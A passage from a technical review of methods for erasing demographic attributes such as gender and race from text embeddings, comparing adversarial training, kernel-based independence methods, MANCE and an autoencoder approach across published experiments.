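On census records, their method almost equalised the share of high-earning women and men whom the model missed. Without the method, the model missed 44.9% of high-earning women and 36.7% of high-earning men. With it, the model missed 44.6% and 43.5%. The gap narrowed because the model got worse for men, and overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

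For word vectors, they used analogies such as "man is to woman as he is to …". The model combines the vectors of the first three words into v = x₂ + x₃ − x₁ and outputs

v − w(w · v)

where training chooses the vector w. If w has length 1, this is a projection that removes the direction w. The adversary tries to predict from the output how far the correct answer lies along the gender direction g, which Zhang and colleagues computed from ten word pairs, as in the 2016 method.

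Without an adversary, the learned vector w was nearly at right angles to the gender direction g, with a dot product of 0.08. With an adversary, the dot product rose to 0.55 and w had a length of 0.96, which puts the two about 55 degrees apart. Adversarial training therefore found a direction related to g but removed only part of the gender component. A vector pointing exactly along g would keep 1 − 0.55², or 70%, of its gender component.

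The only evidence that bias fell is one list of answers to the analogy "he is to she as doctor is to …". The top answers changed from "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée" to "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". Zhang and colleagues explain that "nurse" stayed because it is the nearest neighbour of "doctor" in these vectors. Nissim and colleagues later documented this weakness in analogy tests generally.

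Gonen and Goldberg expected the method to be as superficial as projection, because it relies on the same gender direction. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, tested this with a version in which the adversary is given a word's vector and predicts its position on the he–she line. Training changes the word vectors themselves. The clustering test used the 200 most male-leaning and 200 most female-leaning words.

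| Test | Original | After projection | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.4% | 88.9% | 66% |
| Correlation with neighbours' leanings | 0.884 | 0.693 | 0.431 |

These are large improvements over projection, but the training text was one short book, *Metamorphosis*, with 1,312 different words. The adversarial version also trained for 750 more passes through the text than the other two. Kenna does not report what the extra training would have done without an adversary. She also did not test whether the new vectors were still useful, or whether a classifier could recover the old leanings. The result justifies repeating the experiment on a normal vocabulary, as she recommends.

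### Testing with a fresh attacker

Elazar and Goldberg separated two roles that earlier experiments had merged. The adversary trains together with the encoder to improve it. The attacker is a new classifier, trained after the encoder is finished and used to test what the embeddings still reveal.

The experiments used tweets from DIAL, with dialect standing in for race, and from PAN16, with labels for gender and age. One task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, as judged by emojis that had been deleted from it. The other was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, after user names had been deleted. In each dataset, every combination of task label and attribute was equally common, so a guess at either would be right 50% of the time, and knowing the task label would not help in guessing the attribute. The encoder was a recurrent network, and the task classifier,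 adversary and attacker each had one hidden layer.

First they trained encoders for the tasks alone. An attacker could still predict race from the sentiment encoder's embeddings with 64.5% accuracy, and gender and age from the mention encoder's with 60.1% and 59.4%. Networks trained directly to predict these attributes reached 83.9%, 67.7% and 64.8%. An encoder can therefore pick up an attribute that doesn't help predict the task label. Predictions were more accurate with embeddings from DeepMoji, an existing encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, reaching 84.7% for race, 67.2% for gender and 67.1% for age.

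Then they added an adversary. Its accuracy soon dropped to around 50% and stayed there, which looked like complete success. Fresh attackers did better:

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, with adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
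| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage of race from the sentiment encoder but only about a sixth of the leakage of gender, with leakage measured as accuracy above 50% in predicting the attribute. Training against gender or age lowered task accuracy by about two points in each case and reduced leakage only slightly.

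The test was also hard for the attacker because it trained on the same tweets as the adversary. When Elazar and Goldberg trained the attacker on 166,000 new tweets, its accuracy for race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. The encoder failed to hide the attributes even in the tweets it was trained on. Attackers trained on 90% of these tweets predicted the attributes in the other 10% with between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy.

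Attackers with an average accuracy of 56% can still make much more reliable predictions about some people. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the training ten times with the sentiment encoder and looked for tweets on which at least nine of the ten attackers agreed. They found 946, close to a tenth of the tweets they tested, and the attackers were right about 776 of them, or 82%.

### Why an adversary at chance proves little

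An adversary's accuracy measures only how well one classifier predicts the attribute with its current weights, and training has adjusted the encoder to make those weights fail. Suppose women's texts have the embedding (1, 0), men's texts have (−1, 0), and the adversary's weights are (0, 1). Every text gets a score of 0, so the adversary does no better than guessing. A new classifier trained on these embeddings would quickly learn the weights (1, 0) and make no mistakes.

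The adversary would also learn to tell the groups apart if the embeddings stayed fixed, but the encoder changes at every step, and the difference between the groups may have moved by then. Ganin and Lempitsky had already noted that the embeddings keep changing during training, and that the adversary's loss measures the difference between two groups only if the adversary is optimal. The attacker works on fixed embeddings and can train for as long as necessary. This must explain why the attacker did better in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, since it had the same architecture and training tweets as the adversary.

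If an adversary predicts gender less accurately than chance, the encoder's output still contains information about gender. For example, if the adversary labels every woman's text as a man's and every man's as a woman's, swapping the labels gives perfect predictions. Gradient reversal can push the encoder towards this result because it trains the encoder to increase the adversary's loss, which is highest when the adversary is confidently wrong.

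Zhang and colleagues prove that the prediction is independent of the attribute if even the best possible adversary can guess the attribute no better with the prediction than without it. Their proof that training reaches such a point assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in its own weights and concave in the predictor's. They acknowledge that neural networks seldom satisfy this assumption and describe the training as "hard to get right and often touchy".

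A newly trained attacker is a better test than the adversary used in training, but it is still only one classifier. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that an encoder trained against a weak adversary may still reveal the attribute to a strong one. An attacker's accuracy is therefore a lower bound on how much the embedding reveals.

### Stronger adversaries and where the leak lies

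Elazar and Goldberg tried to improve the adversary. They widened its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varied λ from 0.5 to 5, and trained up to ten adversaries at once, each with different random starting weights. They hoped each adversary would detect a different trace of the attribute.

For race and sentiment, neither a wider adversary nor a different value of λ lowered attacker accuracy below the original 56.0%. Two adversaries raised it slightly, to 57.4%, and five lowered it to 54.8%. With ten, the encoder could no longer learn the task. For gender, five adversaries gave the best result, 54.1%. For age, λ = 5 gave the best result, 53.2%, but task accuracy fell to 69.0%, from 74.7% without an adversary. With the same λ, sentiment prediction stayed at 50%. Results did not improve steadily with the size, weight or number of the adversaries, so someone with a new dataset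 would have to try many settings and test each with an attacker.

They also built an unbalanced version of the sentiment data, since real data are seldom balanced. In this version, 80% of the tweets in one class came from one racial group and 80% in the other class came from the other group, so race helped to predict sentiment. The attackers still trained on balanced data, so they could not score well just by recognising sentiment. Without an adversary, attackers predicted race with 73.5% accuracy, up from 64.5% on balanced data. One adversary reduced this to 60.6%. Wider adversaries were less effective, with attacker accuracy between 63.8% and 69.4%, as were ensembles of two (70.8%) and three (67.9%). Five adversaries reduced attacker accuracy to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%.

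To find the source of the leak, Elazar and Goldberg took apart two sentiment encoders, one trained without an adversary and the other with five. Each consists of a table of word vectors and a recurrent layer that combines them. They joined the table of one to the recurrent layer of the other and trained new attackers:

| | Word vectors trained without adversary | Word vectors trained with adversaries |
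|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layer trained without adversary | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Recurrent layer trained with adversaries | 59.3% | 54.8% |

Replacing the recurrent layer makes much more difference than replacing the word vectors, so most of the leakage comes from how the network combines words, though the word vectors still contribute. Tweets that the attackers consistently got right contained rarer words (such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand") than tweets on which they split evenly, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that such words appear too rarely in training for the adversary to change their vectors much. If so, writers of a dialect with unusual spellings would get the least protection.

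### Demographics or quirks of the data?

An attacker may predict gender better than chance without having learned anything general about men and women. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) distinguish phrases that indicate gender almost anywhere, such as "as a mother", from patterns that hold only in one collection of texts and from pure coincidences.

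They repeated the PAN16 experiments and set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They then applied the same attackers to separately collected tweets and to blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. The table gives the attackers' accuracy, where chance is 50%.

| Texts | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
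|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| New tweets by 100 authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another Twitter collection | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Outside PAN16, the attackers did little better than guessing, apart from one result for age on blogs. This was true even for encoders trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage consisted of correlations specific to one sample and would not bias the model's decisions on new texts.

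In the first row, the attackers also beat chance on authors they had not seen, which makes it hard to attribute everything to coincidence. Their success on these authors could come from topics or habits common to the whole PAN16 collection, or from luck, since 10,000 PAN16 tweets could come from as few as ten people.

The importance of the attacker's failure on other texts depends on the danger. If a company wants to know whether its classifier will treat men and women differently on new kinds of text, an attacker that works on only one collection is weak evidence that it will. If the danger is that someone infers a writer's gender, the test is too lenient, because that person could train an attacker on blogs before attacking blogs. Barrett and colleagues did not try this. They also left out race, for which leakage had been greatest. They say their results don't show whether adversarial training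 is a good or bad way to debias.

### Diverse adversaries and scrubbing

Random starting weights do little to make several adversaries different, and ensembles tend to learn the same thing several times. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty for this. Each adversary first computes a hidden representation of the embedding and then predicts the attribute from it. If Hᵢ is the matrix of these representations for adversary i, the penalty is

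λ_diff Σ ‖Hᵢᵀ Hⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of different adversaries

It is zero when the hidden features of different adversaries are at right angles to each other, so each adversary has to predict the attribute from different features.

They tested this on sentiment and race in DIAL, with training data skewed 80 to 20 and balanced test data. They kept DeepMoji fixed and trained two layers on top of it to produce the embedding. The last two columns give a linear attacker's accuracy in predicting race from the embedding and from the model's output.

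| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Race from embedding | Race from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| INLP | 68.5% | 25.1 points | 66.6% | 66.2% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Ensemble | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Diverse ensemble | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The diverse ensemble had the smallest gap between the two groups, and its results varied less from run to run than those of the ordinary ensemble. Accuracy also rose, presumably because the link between race and sentiment in the training data was absent from the test data. Yet race remained almost as easy to predict from the embedding as before, even for a linear classifier. The adversaries changed how much the model's output depended on race but did not remove the information from the embedding. Han and colleagues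 conclude that none of these methods gives meaningful privacy. They partly blame the fixed DeepMoji encoder, and expect that an unbiased embedding would require retraining it with the adversarial loss.

*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) does retrain the encoder, BERT. Its method, Adversarial Scrubber (AdS), inserts a small network, the scrubber, between BERT and the two classifiers. AdS makes the adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible, rather than as wrong as possible, by maximising the entropy of its predicted probabilities. Entropy is highest when the adversary gives every group the same probability, so the encoder is no longer rewarded when the adversary is confidently wrong.

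They also tried penalising the probability the adversary assigned to the correct group. With two groups, this taught the scrubber to make the adversary predict the opposite group, and a new attacker could still recover the attribute, so they used this penalty only on a dataset with three gender labels.

The table gives F1 scores for fresh attackers and for the task. For the attributes, 50 is the level of random guessing.

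| Dataset, attribute and task | Attribute, no adversary | Attribute, after AdS | Task, no adversary | Task, after AdS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL, race, sentiment | 81.7 | 58.2 | 76.9 | 72.9 |
| PAN16, gender, mention | 68.6 | 48.6 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| PAN16, age, mention | 59.0 | 50.5 | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| Bias in Bios, gender, occupation | 62.3 | 57.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

AdS hides gender on PAN16 without hurting task performance, a much better result than Elazar and Goldberg obtained with a weaker encoder. An attacker can still predict race on DIAL well above chance. For age, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues put the attacker 4.7 points above chance when they compared AdS with the earlier work, although the F1 score suggests that age is completely hidden. The biography results call for caution because a score of 99.9 suggests an easier version of the task. Models in other experiments on Bias in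 Bios predict about 80% of occupations correctly.

Only the scrubber's output is protected in this way. On DIAL, an attacker with access to BERT's output, one step earlier, still scored 69.7. A service that wanted to keep race private would have to make sure nobody obtained those earlier vectors.

### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) compared one adversarial method, AdS, with other methods in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. AdS retrains the whole language model, but they found that a suitable nonlinear classifier could still partly recover the protected attribute afterwards. Their own method, which uses kernels to measure statistical dependence, leaves the language model unchanged and kept more task accuracy at every level of removal. They also describe adversarial models as hard to train.

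Saillenfest and Lemberger also judge that methods based on gradient reversal do not fully remove demographic information. They base this on earlier research, since their own experiments compare only methods that edit finished embeddings.

Adversarial training does better when the aim is fairer predictions. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) used it on image classifiers, some of which first identify concepts that people can understand and then use them to choose a label. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 0.7% to 1.3% and gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than deleting the concepts associated with gender.

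## Statistical independence: hiding an attribute from nonlinear classifiers

In the earlier example, the two numbers in each embedding have matching signs in women's texts and opposite signs in men's. Suppose these embeddings lie at the corners of a square, with a quarter of all texts at each corner: (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for women, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for men. Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so the embeddings are already linearly guarded and LEACE would leave them unchanged. Yet the product of the two numbers is 1 for every text by a woman and −1 for every text by a man.

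To hide gender from every classifier, an embedding has to be statistically independent of it. If X is the embedding and A the attribute, this means that

P(A = woman | X = x) = P(A = woman) for every x

or, equivalently, that women's and men's embeddings have the same distribution and not just the same mean. Anything a program computes from X is then independent of A too, so no classifier can beat a constant guess. The square violates this condition as badly as possible, since the probability is 1 at two corners and 0 at the others. But each number on its own is independent of gender: half of the texts with a positive first number are by women. A method that checked the numbers one at a time would find nothing to remove.

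Mutual information measures how far two things are from being independent:

I(X; A) = H(A) − H(A | X)

H(A) is the entropy of the attribute, or the uncertainty about it in bits, and H(A | X) is the uncertainty that remains when the embedding is known. In the square, gender is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit, and the embedding determines it completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The mutual information between gender and the first number alone is 0. An attacker can still beat chance when the mutual information is small. If 40% of the texts at each corner came from the other gender, the mutual information would be only 0.03 bits, but the best attacker would be right 60% of the time.

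Deleting the second number hides gender completely, because both groups then have the values 1 and −1 equally often. A linear edit can therefore hide gender from nonlinear classifiers, but only if it removes the right direction. Deleting the component along one diagonal of the square would put all of one gender's texts at 0 and none of the other's, so a nonlinear classifier could still tell the two groups apart.

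### One kernel at a time

One approach is to make the problem linear. Adding the product of the two numbers as a third coordinate turns each corner (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). The group means become (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), which differ, so a linear method can find the gender information and delete it. With hundreds of dimensions, there are too many products to write out. A kernel is a function that avoids this by returning the dot product of two expanded vectors without computing the vectors themselves. Different kernels correspond to different expansions, some with infinitely many coordinates.

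In *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) adapted the game behind R-LACE to kernel spaces. Their method stopped certain nonlinear classifiers from recovering gender. But they found no single kernel space that held all the gender information, and they concluded that guarding against all nonlinear classifiers at once is hard.

Akbari and colleagues explain that this happens because linear erasure in an expanded space protects against classifiers that are linear in that space, but an attacker may be nonlinear there too. In the example, deleting the third coordinate leaves the original square, (x₁, x₂), and an attacker can recover the deleted coordinate by multiplying x₁ and x₂. The approach would guarantee independence if the expanded embeddings had a roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, but nothing ensures that they do. The same objection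 applies to kSAL, the kernel version of spectral attribute removal.

### Making two distributions match

Two other methods train a neural network to edit the embeddings. Somnath Basu Roy Chowdhury and Snigdha Chaturvedi introduced FaRM in 2022, and *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) added a kernel version, KRaM. Both draw on rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits it takes to store data to a given precision. Widely scattered data take more bits, so the methods scatter the embeddings within each group by increasing the number of bits needed to store them, so that the embeddings no longer share a feature that identifies the group. Both methods can handle continuous attributes, such as exact age.

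Saillenfest and Lemberger object that the networks in FaRM and KRaM compute invertible functions, which become only nearly non-invertible through training, whereas erasure has to destroy information. A flexible network may also damage content that has nothing to do with the attribute. Their own method, LEOPARD, goes back to an orthogonal projection but chooses it by a stricter criterion than equal means. The user decides how many dimensions to keep, and training looks for the projection after which the two groups' distributions differ least. The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

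MMD² = average k(x, x′) over pairs of women's texts + the same average for men's texts − 2 × the average over mixed pairs

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian kernel k is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart; σ sets how quickly. If the groups have the same distribution, mixed pairs are as similar on average as pairs from the same group, and the MMD is 0. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is 0 only if the distributions are identical. With an ordinary dot product in place of k, the MMD would compare only the groups' means.

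With σ² = 2 in the square, two texts by women are at the same corner half of the time (k = 1) and at opposite corners the other half (k = 0.14), so k averages 0.57. The average for two texts by men is the same. A woman's text and a man's are always at neighbouring corners (k = 0.37). MMD² is therefore 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40, and deleting the second number reduces it to 0.

On real embeddings the MMD does not reach 0, and Saillenfest and Lemberger found that strong linear traces of the attribute could persist after training. They therefore recommend a cascaded version, which first equalises the means with an orthogonal form of LEACE and then fits the LEOPARD projection in the remaining dimensions. The table gives their results on Bias in Bios, with 768-dimensional BERT embeddings and a neural network as the attacker.

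| Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Chance | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEOPARD hides gender at least as well as the two networks and, with 150 dimensions, preserves much more occupation information. But the linear methods R-LACE and LEACE delete only one direction from BERT and lose at most two points of occupation accuracy, whereas LEOPARD deletes more than 600 directions and loses over 14 points.

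FaRM does better than LEOPARD on a second measure, minimum description length. This is the number of bits needed to transmit the gender labels with the help of a classifier that learns along the way, so it also reflects how much effort an attack takes. It was 237 kilobits after FaRM and about 193 after LEOPARD.

On tweets, LEOPARD did worse than the networks FaRM and KRaM. With 15 dimensions kept, LEOPARD left race predictable with 57.2% accuracy and lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%. With FaRM and KRaM, accuracy was 53.7% for race and 73.9% for sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger blame LEOPARD's restriction to linear projections. If an attribute is encoded nonlinearly across many dimensions, a projection can remove it only by deleting all of them.

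### Obliviator: measuring dependence after the edit

Obliviator (Akbari and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses a neural network as its editor and minimises a direct measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC is based on pairs of smooth functions, f of the embedding and g of the attribute, whose values rise and fall together. In the square, f could be a smoothed version of the product x₁x₂, and g could be 1 for women and −1 for men. HSIC takes the pair with the largest covariance, then the next-largest pair at right angles to it, and so on, and adds up the squares of these covariances. With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is 0 exactly when the embedding and the attribute are independent.

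No search over functions is necessary in practice. For n texts,

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / n²

where K holds the kernel similarity of every pair of embeddings, L holds the similarity of every pair of attribute values, and H subtracts averages. The formula checks whether texts with similar embeddings tend to share the attribute. If L is 1 for two texts by the same gender and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² × MMD², where p is the share of texts by women. In the square this gives 0.40/8, or 0.05. For an attribute with two values, LEOPARD and Obliviator thus penalise the same quantity up to a constant, and the real difference lies in the edits they allow and in how they preserve other information.

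Obliviator differs from the 2022 kernel method in where it applies the kernel. The earlier method expands the embeddings and then edits them. Obliviator edits first and measures dependence on the result, so if the edited embedding still had the form (x₁, x₂), the kernel would detect the product again. This makes the problem harder, because no formula gives the best edit. Obliviator approaches it in rounds of two steps:

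1. **Train an encoder.** A small neural network turns the current embeddings Xᵢ into new ones, Z. Training minimises HSIC(Z, A) − τ₁ HSIC(Z, X) − τ₂ HSIC(Z, Xᵢ) − τ₃ HSIC(Z, Y), where X is the original embedding, Y the task label and the τs are weights. The first term hides the attribute and the others preserve content. Users who have no task labels leave out the last term.
2. **Realign the result.** An eigenvalue problem yields functions of Z that covary as strongly as possible with X, Xᵢ and Y but have zero covariance with the attribute. Their values become the embeddings for the next round.

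The method includes the second step because HSIC sums strong and weak relationships into one number. While training hides the attribute, it can raise this total by keeping a few strong relationships and losing weak ones, including those that matter to the task. Realignment makes the weak relationships easier to detect in the next round. Without repeated rounds, a single encoder with one or four hidden layers stopped improving before it had hidden gender.

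Akbari and colleagues tested each method with ten attackers and reported the result of the most successful one. Three attackers were training runs of a neural network with two hidden layers, and seven were support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, each with different settings. Obliviator brought the best attacker close to chance on every dataset. The table shows how many points above chance the best attacker scored against the best earlier method. The comparison included FaRM and KRaM but not LEOPARD.

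| Dataset and task | Fine-tuned BERT | Frozen BERT |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL, mention | 12 | 12 |
| DIAL, sentiment | 13 | 9 |
| Bias in Bios, occupation | 14 | 8 |

"Fine-tuned" means that BERT was first trained on the task, and "frozen" means that it was not. Obliviator also used the task labels in the fine-tuned comparison, so the embeddings are not the only difference between the two columns.

These gaps are larger than those Saillenfest and Lemberger reported for the same earlier methods. With KRaM on frozen BERT, they found that gender could be predicted about 3 points above chance, while Akbari and colleagues found at least 8. Saillenfest and Lemberger used the standard neural network classifier from the scikit-learn library and averaged five runs, while Akbari and colleagues took the maximum of ten. The two groups also trained the methods separately, so the attackers may not explain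 the whole difference.

Removing the last few points of gender accuracy takes most of the computing time. On frozen BERT embeddings of biographies, Obliviator needed 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance. Most of the loss in occupation accuracy also occurs late in the erasure process.

How much occupation accuracy is lost depends on the language model. With embeddings from DeepSeek, a 7-billion-parameter model, and with occupation labels available, Obliviator reduced gender prediction on Bias in Bios to chance, with what Akbari and colleagues describe as mild degradation of occupation accuracy. They suggest that larger models separate gender from occupation more cleanly, and that the trade-off measured on BERT is due more to BERT than to the link between gender and jobs.

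Skewed training samples make the trade-off worse. Using DeepMoji embeddings of tweets, Akbari and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English and used the opposite share for sad tweets. They stopped the erasure when an attacker's accuracy at predicting race fell to 55%.

| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
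|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

On balanced data, hiding race lowers sentiment accuracy by less than a point. At 80% skew, it removes most of the sentiment information in the embedding. Akbari and colleagues attribute this loss to a biased estimate of HSIC. In the skewed sample, sentiment predicts race, so an eraser fitted only to that sample will tend to remove sentiment along with race.

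### MANCE: edits that stay among natural embeddings

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, attribute much of the collateral damage to edits that move embeddings to places where no real text would put them. A language model's embeddings do not fill the available space evenly. They lie near a curved surface of far fewer dimensions, a manifold, and Avitan and colleagues propose that edits along this surface will spare more of the other content than equally effective edits in arbitrary directions. Their method, which they published in July 2026, works on one embedding at a time:

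1. Train a neural network to predict the attribute, and compute the direction in which a small change to the embedding would alter the prediction most.
2. Find the embedding's nearest neighbours among the unedited embeddings, and the few directions in which these neighbours vary most. Close to the embedding, these directions approximate the surface.
3. Keep only the part of the first direction that lies along the surface, giving more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary a lot.
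4. Move the embedding along the result, by at most a tenth of its average distance to its neighbours.

MANCE repeats this for 60 rounds and trains a new network every eight. Before these rounds, the strongest version, MANCE++, applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most. In the square, the groups have equal means, but the two numbers have a covariance of 1 among women's texts and −1 among men's, so this second step still has a difference to remove. On real biographies, a neural network still predicted gender about 15 points above chance after both steps. The 60 rounds reduced this to 1 point.

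Avitan and colleagues ran 119 experiments, 80 on images of faces and 39 on text. The text experiments combined 13 language models with three attributes: gender in biographies, the safety of answers, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They limited how much accuracy a method could lose on a control task, such as predicting occupation, and compared how well each method hid the attribute under that limit. MANCE++ brought gender prediction to within half a point of chance on 12 of the 13 models with a limit of 5 points, and on 3 models with a limit of 1 point. Obliviator did so on none at either limit. It can reach chance on gender, but it loses more occupation accuracy in doing so.

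A version meant to isolate the effect of the manifold edited embeddings in any direction, and it left between 6 and 10 points of leakage on average in the text experiments. But it also replaced each embedding's separate step limit with one step size for all, so some of its failures may come from steps that were too long.

The scores probably overstate somewhat how well the methods hide the attribute. The experimenters picked the best round of each iterative method by its results on the test texts, which favours methods with many rounds to choose from. Each text experiment also used only 12,000 examples, 7,200 of them for training, so the attackers had little data to learn from.

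### An autoencoder that receives the attribute separately

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a simpler way to preserve content. An encoder turns the original embedding X into an edited one, Z. During training, a decoder tries to reconstruct X from Z and the attribute A together. Training minimises

‖X − decoder(Z, A)‖² + λ HSIC(Z, A)

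Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, Z only has to contain the other information needed for reconstruction. In the square, the encoder can keep the first number and drop the second. The decoder can then compute the second number from the first and the writer's gender, because a woman's two numbers match and a man's are opposites. Reconstruction is perfect, and Z is independent of gender.

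Simai and colleagues prove that, in such a case, no other edit could have kept more. The proof takes four steps:

1. The encoder computes Z from X alone, so once X is known, the attribute adds nothing to what can be known about Z. Hence I(X; Z) = I((X, A); Z).
2. The right-hand side equals I(A; Z) + I(X; Z | A), where the last term is the information that Z and X share once the attribute is known. If Z is independent of A, the first term is 0.
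3. Therefore I(X; Z) = H(X | A) − H(X | Z, A).
4. H(X | A) is fixed by the data. The subtracted term cannot be negative, and perfect reconstruction makes it 0, so I(X; Z) is as large as it can be for any Z that is computed from X and independent of A.

The four corners of the square carry 2 bits of information. Once gender is known, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the encoder keeps that bit.

This theorem assumes that Z is already independent of A, and the protection that Simai and colleagues call perfect nonlinear guardedness comes entirely from that assumption. The proof shows that exact reconstruction then preserves as much information as possible, which is a reason to prefer reconstruction over the HSIC terms that Obliviator uses to preserve content. Halving every number in an embedding loses no information, but it changes HSIC because the texts become more similar under a Gaussian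 kernel. Obliviator prevents this simple case by rescaling its embeddings, but the embedding with the highest HSIC is still not, in general, the most informative one. HSIC remains suitable for the hiding term because it is zero exactly when mutual information is zero.

Simai and colleagues need a further assumption to claim that Z preserves all the other content of the text. They assume that some process combines the attribute, A, with everything else, U, to produce the embedding, that both can be recovered from it, and that U is independent of A. Independence fails for biographies, because occupation is part of U and women make up a much larger share of nurses than of surgeons. Simai and colleagues call the assumption idealised, and they used a simulation to test how much depends on it. They made an attribute with four values depend more and more on one of three hidden numbers. An attacker's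 accuracy stayed near the chance level of 25% throughout, and the two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable from Z. The third became harder to recover as its link with the attribute grew stronger, though most of it survived when the link was moderate. Because the simulation had only three hidden numbers, it is better evidence of the pattern of the loss than of its likely size in real text.

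On Bias in Bios, the autoencoder, which used no occupation labels, preserved more information about occupation than Obliviator at similar levels of gender leakage. The table gives approximate accuracies, and the ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without occupation labels. Always guessing the more common gender would give 53.7% accuracy.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
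|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Before erasure, occupation accuracy was about 81% on BERT, 85% on DeepSeek and 83% on LLaMA. The LLaMA row looks the best, but gender can still be predicted there at more than 9 points above chance. The DeepSeek row is hard to reconcile with Akbari and colleagues' report of only mild degradation, since even 70% accuracy would be a loss of about 15 points. Simai and colleagues ran Obliviator themselves, and a method's inventors often get better results from it than other people do. Simai and colleagues did not compare the autoencoder with MANCE.

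### What a failed attack proves

An attacker's accuracy is only a lower bound on what an embedding reveals, so a failed attack may just mean that the classifier was the wrong one. Akbari and colleagues tested one encoder with four hidden layers and found that neural network attackers performed at chance on its output, while a support vector machine reached about 80% accuracy. When they compressed the same output into fewer dimensions, the neural networks reached similar accuracy, which showed that the original output had contained gender information in a form that was difficult for these networks to learn.

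An attacker who knows how the edit works may also be able to undo it. Simai and colleagues showed this with toxic language instead of a demographic attribute. The MiMiC method gives the embeddings of toxic and non-toxic prompts the same mean and covariance. New classifiers recognised toxicity with 86.8% accuracy before the edit and 71.3% after it, but inverting the edit raised accuracy to 84.9%. An invertible edit leaves the mutual information between the embeddings and the attribute unchanged, so it can only make the attribute harder to read. Their autoencoder compresses the embeddings and has no inverse, but classifiers still reached 77.1% on its output, partly because the topic of a prompt predicts its toxicity.

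If several types of classifier fail to recover an attribute, that is stronger evidence that it is hidden than if only one type fails. Simai and colleagues tested their edited embeddings with three further types of classifier. On biographies, none was more than about 3 points above chance. On the tweets from DIAL's mention task, where chance was 50.1%, a neural network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine with 56.0%, and a classifier that looks up the most similar tweets with 57.3%. Testing with the neural network alone would have missed most of the leakage.

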